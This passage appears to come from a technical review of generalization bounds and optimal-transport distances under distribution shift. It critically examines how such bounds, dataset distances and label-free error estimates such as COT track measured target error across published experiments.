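A bound can pass one comparison with measured error and fail another. Suppose a hypothesis has risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three targets, under a loss of at most 1. Bounds of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 are valid and rank the targets correctly, but are vacuous. Bounds of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 are valid and informative, but rank the targets in the wrong order. Estimates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 rank the targets correctly, but are not upper bounds. Experiments therefore have to check separately whether a bound lies above the error, whether it lies below the maximum loss, and whether it ranks targets or models correctly.

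### Below the vacuous level

In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) list 25 bounds for domain adaptation and find that none of the original papers computed its bound in full. Three of the 25 use a Wasserstein distance, including those of Shen et al. and Courty et al. The distance is tractable, but all three bounds also contain λ or a similar term, which cannot be computed without target labels.

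Breitholtz and Johansson computed four other bounds for neural networks on two tasks, one with images of digits and one with X-rays. They chose favourable conditions, with pure covariate shift and a source that covers the target. Even so, all four bounds exceeded 1 in their standard form. Much of the excess came from sampling terms. The four bounds are of a type called PAC-Bayes, which covers networks whose weights vary randomly around their trained values. Such bounds charge for the KL divergence between this distribution of weights and a prior, a distribution fixed before seeing the data. In a classic version, the charge is

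(KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, it exceeds 1 once the KL divergence passes 5,000, and training moves the weights of a deep network far from any uninformed prior. Some of the bounds became tight when the prior came from a short training run on part of the source sample.

One of the four bounds measures shift by the MMD, and replacing this with W1 under the kernel distance could not have tightened it.

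### Enzymes, coloured digits and pictures

Chen and Xia, whose bound has the concept-shift term S in place of λ, computed it on three real tasks, using the absolute error.

| Task | Data | Source and target | Space for input shift | Points compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme stability | 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families | 60 families against each of the other 120 | 20 raw features | target families |
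| ColoredMNIST | 70,000 coloured digits in two classes | mixture of the training domains against the test domain | 128 learned features | checkpoints every 100 steps, up to 5,000 |
| PACS | 9,991 pictures in several styles | mixture of the training domains against the test domain | 2,048 learned features | checkpoints every 20 steps, up to 1,000 |

On the enzymes, the bound was slightly higher than the error overall. On ColoredMNIST, the bound followed the error across checkpoints. On PACS, it was much looser but still rose and fell with the error within each run. Chen and Xia plot these results but don't give correlation coefficients.

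For the three-layer enzyme network, a semidefinite programme (an optimisation over matrices) gives an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant K. For the image tasks, the hypothesis is only the final layer, a linear map followed by softmax. When outputs are compared by the sum of their absolute differences, K is half the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The bound uses the empirical source risk with no allowance for the complexity of the hypothesis class, so a computed value above the measured error is encouraging but not a guarantee.

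The enzyme result is the most relevant to ranking targets, because each point is a different target. But a family has only 50 mutations on average, and with that many examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true error only to within 0.19 times the loss's range at 95% confidence. The half-sample correction splits those examples again, so noise could move individual families above or below the line. Chen and Xia also chose the 60 families with the lowest pretraining error as sources, so the other 120 may be less like the sources than if the choice had been random.

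In the image tasks, 50 checkpoints from one run share a target, a training set and most of their training history. Agreement between the bound and measured target error across these checkpoints shows that the bound can track error during training, but it is little evidence of whether the bound could be used to predict which of several new targets would have the lowest error.

Chen and Xia compared ordinary training with two methods that align the features of the training domains, one by their covariances (CORAL) and one by the MMD. On ColoredMNIST, both alignment methods gave smaller bounds and lower errors. Absolute error can fall without any more answers being correct. If a classifier lowers the probability it gives the wrong class from 0.9 to 0.6, its absolute error falls by the same amount, but its answer is still wrong. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced the benchmark that contains ColoredMNIST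 and PACS in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They found that ordinary training did at least as well overall as eight popular alternatives, with an average accuracy of 52.0% on ColoredMNIST and 85.7% on PACS. A tight bound on the PACS error rate would therefore be about 14%.

### When the target labels are already in the bound

S requires target labels, so the bound can only explain an error after the fact. Using those labels also makes it easier for the bound to correlate with the error. Suppose every source label is 50, and three targets have labels of 60, 70 and 80. A hypothesis that always answers 50 has K = 0 and no source error. Its target errors are 10, 20 and 30, and S takes the same values under any coupling. The bound therefore matches the error perfectly, although the inputs play no part. Chen and Xia attribute the poor results on new enzyme families mainly to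 concept shift. Some of the agreement between bound and error on those families could likewise come from differences between source and target labels.

Their appendix gives figures for one ColoredMNIST target, the domain in which the relation between colour and label reverses. At the last checkpoint of ordinary training, the estimate of S ranged from 1.45 to 1.49 as β varied. The Euclidean distance between different one-hot labels (vectors with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere) is √2, or 1.41, so the estimate must use a larger distance. It is consistent with the sum of absolute differences, which puts different labels 2 apart. On that scale, the coupling joins examples with different labels 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% if the labels were unrelated and equally common. The concept-shift term alone is then almost three quarters of the vacuous level, 2. A high value is appropriate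 here because a classifier that relies on colour will usually be wrong, but detecting the reversal requires target labels.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a clearer case of a built-in correlation. It studies conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. A label enters the set if its score is below a threshold calibrated on source data. After a shift, the set may contain the true label less or more often than intended, and the difference is the coverage gap. On six datasets, the W1 distance between calibration and test scores had a consistently high rank correlation with the average coverage gap. Some correlation is expected because both quantities depend on the same scores.

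Because the scores are single numbers, the W1 distance between the source and target score distributions is the integral of |F_S − F_T|, the gap between their cumulative distributions. The coverage gap at a given threshold is the value of |F_S − F_T| there. W1 and the average coverage gap therefore add up the same differences with different weights, so they should correlate strongly. Computing W1 here also requires target labels, because it uses the test scores of the true labels.

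### A synthetic comparison with Zhao's bound

The bound of Zhao and colleagues requires evaluating the source and target labelling functions at the same inputs, so Chen and Xia compared it with theirs on synthetic data, where both functions are known. The source inputs followed a standard Gaussian in 10 dimensions, and each label was a logistic function of ⟨w, x⟩, with ‖w‖ = 1. To create targets, they moved the inputs in a random direction, rotated w, or added a constant inside the logistic function. The learner was also a logistic regression. They reported that their bound became tighter than Zhao's as any of these shifts grew.

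Which bound adds less for input shift depends on how steep the learner is. A logistic regression has K = ‖w‖/4, which is 0.25 for a learner that matches the source. If the inputs are translated by a length of 1 and the labelling function doesn't change, Chen and Xia's input term is 0.25 at β = 0, and in a typical direction S adds about 0.05, for a total of 0.30. Zhao's divergence equals TV in this case, which is 0.38, and the gap between the labelling functions is zero. With weights four times as large, K would be 1 and the input term alone would be 1, while Zhao's divergence would still be 0.38.

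The order also reverses for long translations, because W1 grows without limit while the divergence is bounded. At length 4, the shift term is about 1.2 in Chen and Xia's bound and 0.95 in Zhao's. The true risk hardly changes in any of these cases, because the learner's labelling function is nearly correct everywhere.

### Distances between datasets as predictors of transfer

Other work uses transport distances to choose a source dataset for pretraining. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, define the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which can compare datasets with different sets of classes. It represents each class by the distribution of its inputs. In the version of order 2, the squared cost of moving a labelled example (x, y) to (x′, y′) is

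‖x − x′‖² + W2(inputs of class y, inputs of class y′)².

The OTDD does not depend on class names. In the two-point example with swapped labels, each source class has the same inputs as the target class with the opposite label, so the OTDD is 0 even though a classifier transferred unchanged has a target risk of 1. The OTDD therefore cannot bound the target risk of an unchanged classifier, but this does not matter if one retrains the final layers on target labels, as Alvarez-Melis and Fusi did.

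Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020) compared the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) with transfer performance on five datasets of small images, showing digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing. For each pair, they pretrained a small network on one dataset, retrained its top three layers on the other, and measured how much the error changed compared with training on the target alone. Over 10 runs per pair, they reported a strong, significant correlation between this change and the OTDD. They found the same for seven text datasets, using BERT, an early pretrained language model, with only 100 target examples per class. For many text pairs, training on another dataset first gave much worse results than starting from BERT directly.

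*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) reports weaker correlations in a later repetition. It introduces a faster, sliced version of the OTDD and measures transfer by the difference in accuracy instead of the relative change in error. On the small images, the rank correlation was about 0.40 for the exact, Gaussian and sliced versions, and 0.37 and 0.16 for two other transport-based distances. On text, the exact and sliced versions both had a linear correlation of 0.48, or 23% of the variance. The exact distance was computed from 10,000 points per image dataset and 5,000 per text dataset, so sampling error may have weakened its correlations.

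Five datasets give only 20 ordered pairs. With 20 independent pairs, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, but pairs that share a dataset are not independent. The OTDD is symmetric, so it gives the same value for transfer from MNIST to USPS (two collections of digits) as for the reverse, even if transfer works much better in one direction.

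### A score for whether to transfer

Zhan and Zeng report much higher correlations for their bound, which adds a W1 distance between inputs and another between labels to the source risk. In image tests, they transferred networks from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to subtasks of CIFAR-100. Each setting had either 49 subtasks that varied in the number of target examples or 80 that varied in the number of classes. The correlation between the bound and the target loss was between 0.95 and 0.99 in every setting.

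These correlations are weak evidence for W1. Zhan and Zeng fixed the multiplier of the input distance at 0.001, so a W1 of 10 adds only 0.01 to the bound. The subtasks also differ along a single scale, the number of classes. As it rises from 21 to 100, the cross-entropy of random guessing rises from 3.0 to 4.6, and any quantity that rises or falls steadily with the number of classes will correlate strongly with the loss. LEEP, a competing score based on the likelihood of the target labels, had correlations of 0.99 or more with the loss in nearly all these tests. But when the number of examples varied instead, its correlations were between −0.86 and −0.95, so LEEP is not a reliable predictor of the loss despite its high correlations in the first tests.

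On a regression task of predicting the remaining life of aircraft engines, the bound's correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.97 over six pairs of datasets. LogME, a score that measures how well the features fit the target labels, had correlations of 0.49 to 0.95 in absolute value. The two correlations were within 0.05 of each other on every pair.

Zhan and Zeng also subtract the risk of a model trained only on the target, and recommend transfer if the result is negative. This rule was right for 267 of the 294 engine subtasks, but always giving the more common answer for each pair of datasets would have been right for 269. For the three pairs whose source was the dataset with one working condition and one fault type, the rule recommended transfer for all 147 subtasks, including the 23 where transfer did harm. The published consistency scores do not reflect these errors. Zhan and Zeng define the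 score as the share of recommended transfers that help, which is 40/49, or 0.82, for one of these pairs, but their table gives 1, the share of helpful transfers that the rule recommends.

Source error alone does nearly as well across pairs. The source model with the lower error helped in most subtasks on all three targets, and the other helped on only one of its three, so a rule based only on source error would get five of the six pairs right.

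### Predicting error without target labels

A forecast of target error has to rely on unlabelled target data. The simplest forecast uses the classifier's confidence, which is its highest predicted probability for each input. If confidence is accurate on average, the error rate is 1 minus the mean confidence. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this estimate is a W1 distance between the predicted probabilities and the labels the classifier predicts. The paper's method, COT, replaces those predicted labels with the source labels, assuming that class proportions are the same in source and target. The ground cost is the largest difference in the probability of any class.

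For example, suppose two classes are equally common in the source. On the target, the classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.9 for 80% of the inputs and 0.1 for the rest. The confidence estimate of the error rate is 0.1. To match the equal source proportions, COT has to assign 30% of all inputs to the second class even though the classifier favours the first, at a cost of 0.9 each. The other 70% go to the class the classifier favours, at a cost of 0.1 each. COT's estimate is the average cost, 0.34. If the target classes are also equally common, at least 30% of the predictions are wrong, so COT is closer to the true error rate.

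If the true proportions are 80% and 20% and the confidence is accurate, the error rate is 0.1, which COT overestimates. If the classes are equally common but a confident classifier swaps them, the error rate is 1 but COT gives 0.1, so COT is an estimate, not an upper bound. Lu and colleagues prove only that COT is never below the confidence estimate, and give a lower limit that depends on the mismatch between predicted and true class proportions.

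They tested COT on 11 benchmarks, together with a variant, COTT, which measures the share of inputs whose transport cost exceeds a threshold set on held-out source data. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error, in percentage points, for some of the tests. It also shows the better of the two versions of thresholded confidence, a similar method that doesn't use transport.

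| | Confidence | Thresholded confidence | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.10 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 10.34 | 1.59 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object within each class | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.62 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COT or COTT was best in 13 of the 17 rows of the full comparison. One of those rows is doubtful because two image datasets have identical results for every method except COTT, which suggests a copying error. Their advantage was largest where confidence badly underestimated the error.

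Simpler methods did better on the two language tasks, which used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. For CivilComments, reweighting the source error by confidence gave a difference of 0.86 points, compared with 4.68 for COTT. Lu and colleagues attribute COTT's result to changes in class proportions in this dataset, which lead it to overestimate the error. DistilBERT is much smaller than the language models of 2026, so these results may not carry over to them.

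Recent work continues both approaches. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the same distance between predicted probabilities and training labels to monitor radar detectors, with and without a threshold. They report that both versions consistently beat the usual label-free methods on measured radar data. The estimate still takes the class proportions from the training data, so it can be too high if the objects a radar looks for become rarer after deployment. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with how evenly the predictions spread over the classes, and does not measure a distance between domains. In the two-class example, the 80:20 split of the answers is itself a warning sign if one expects equal proportions, and one can detect it without a transport plan.
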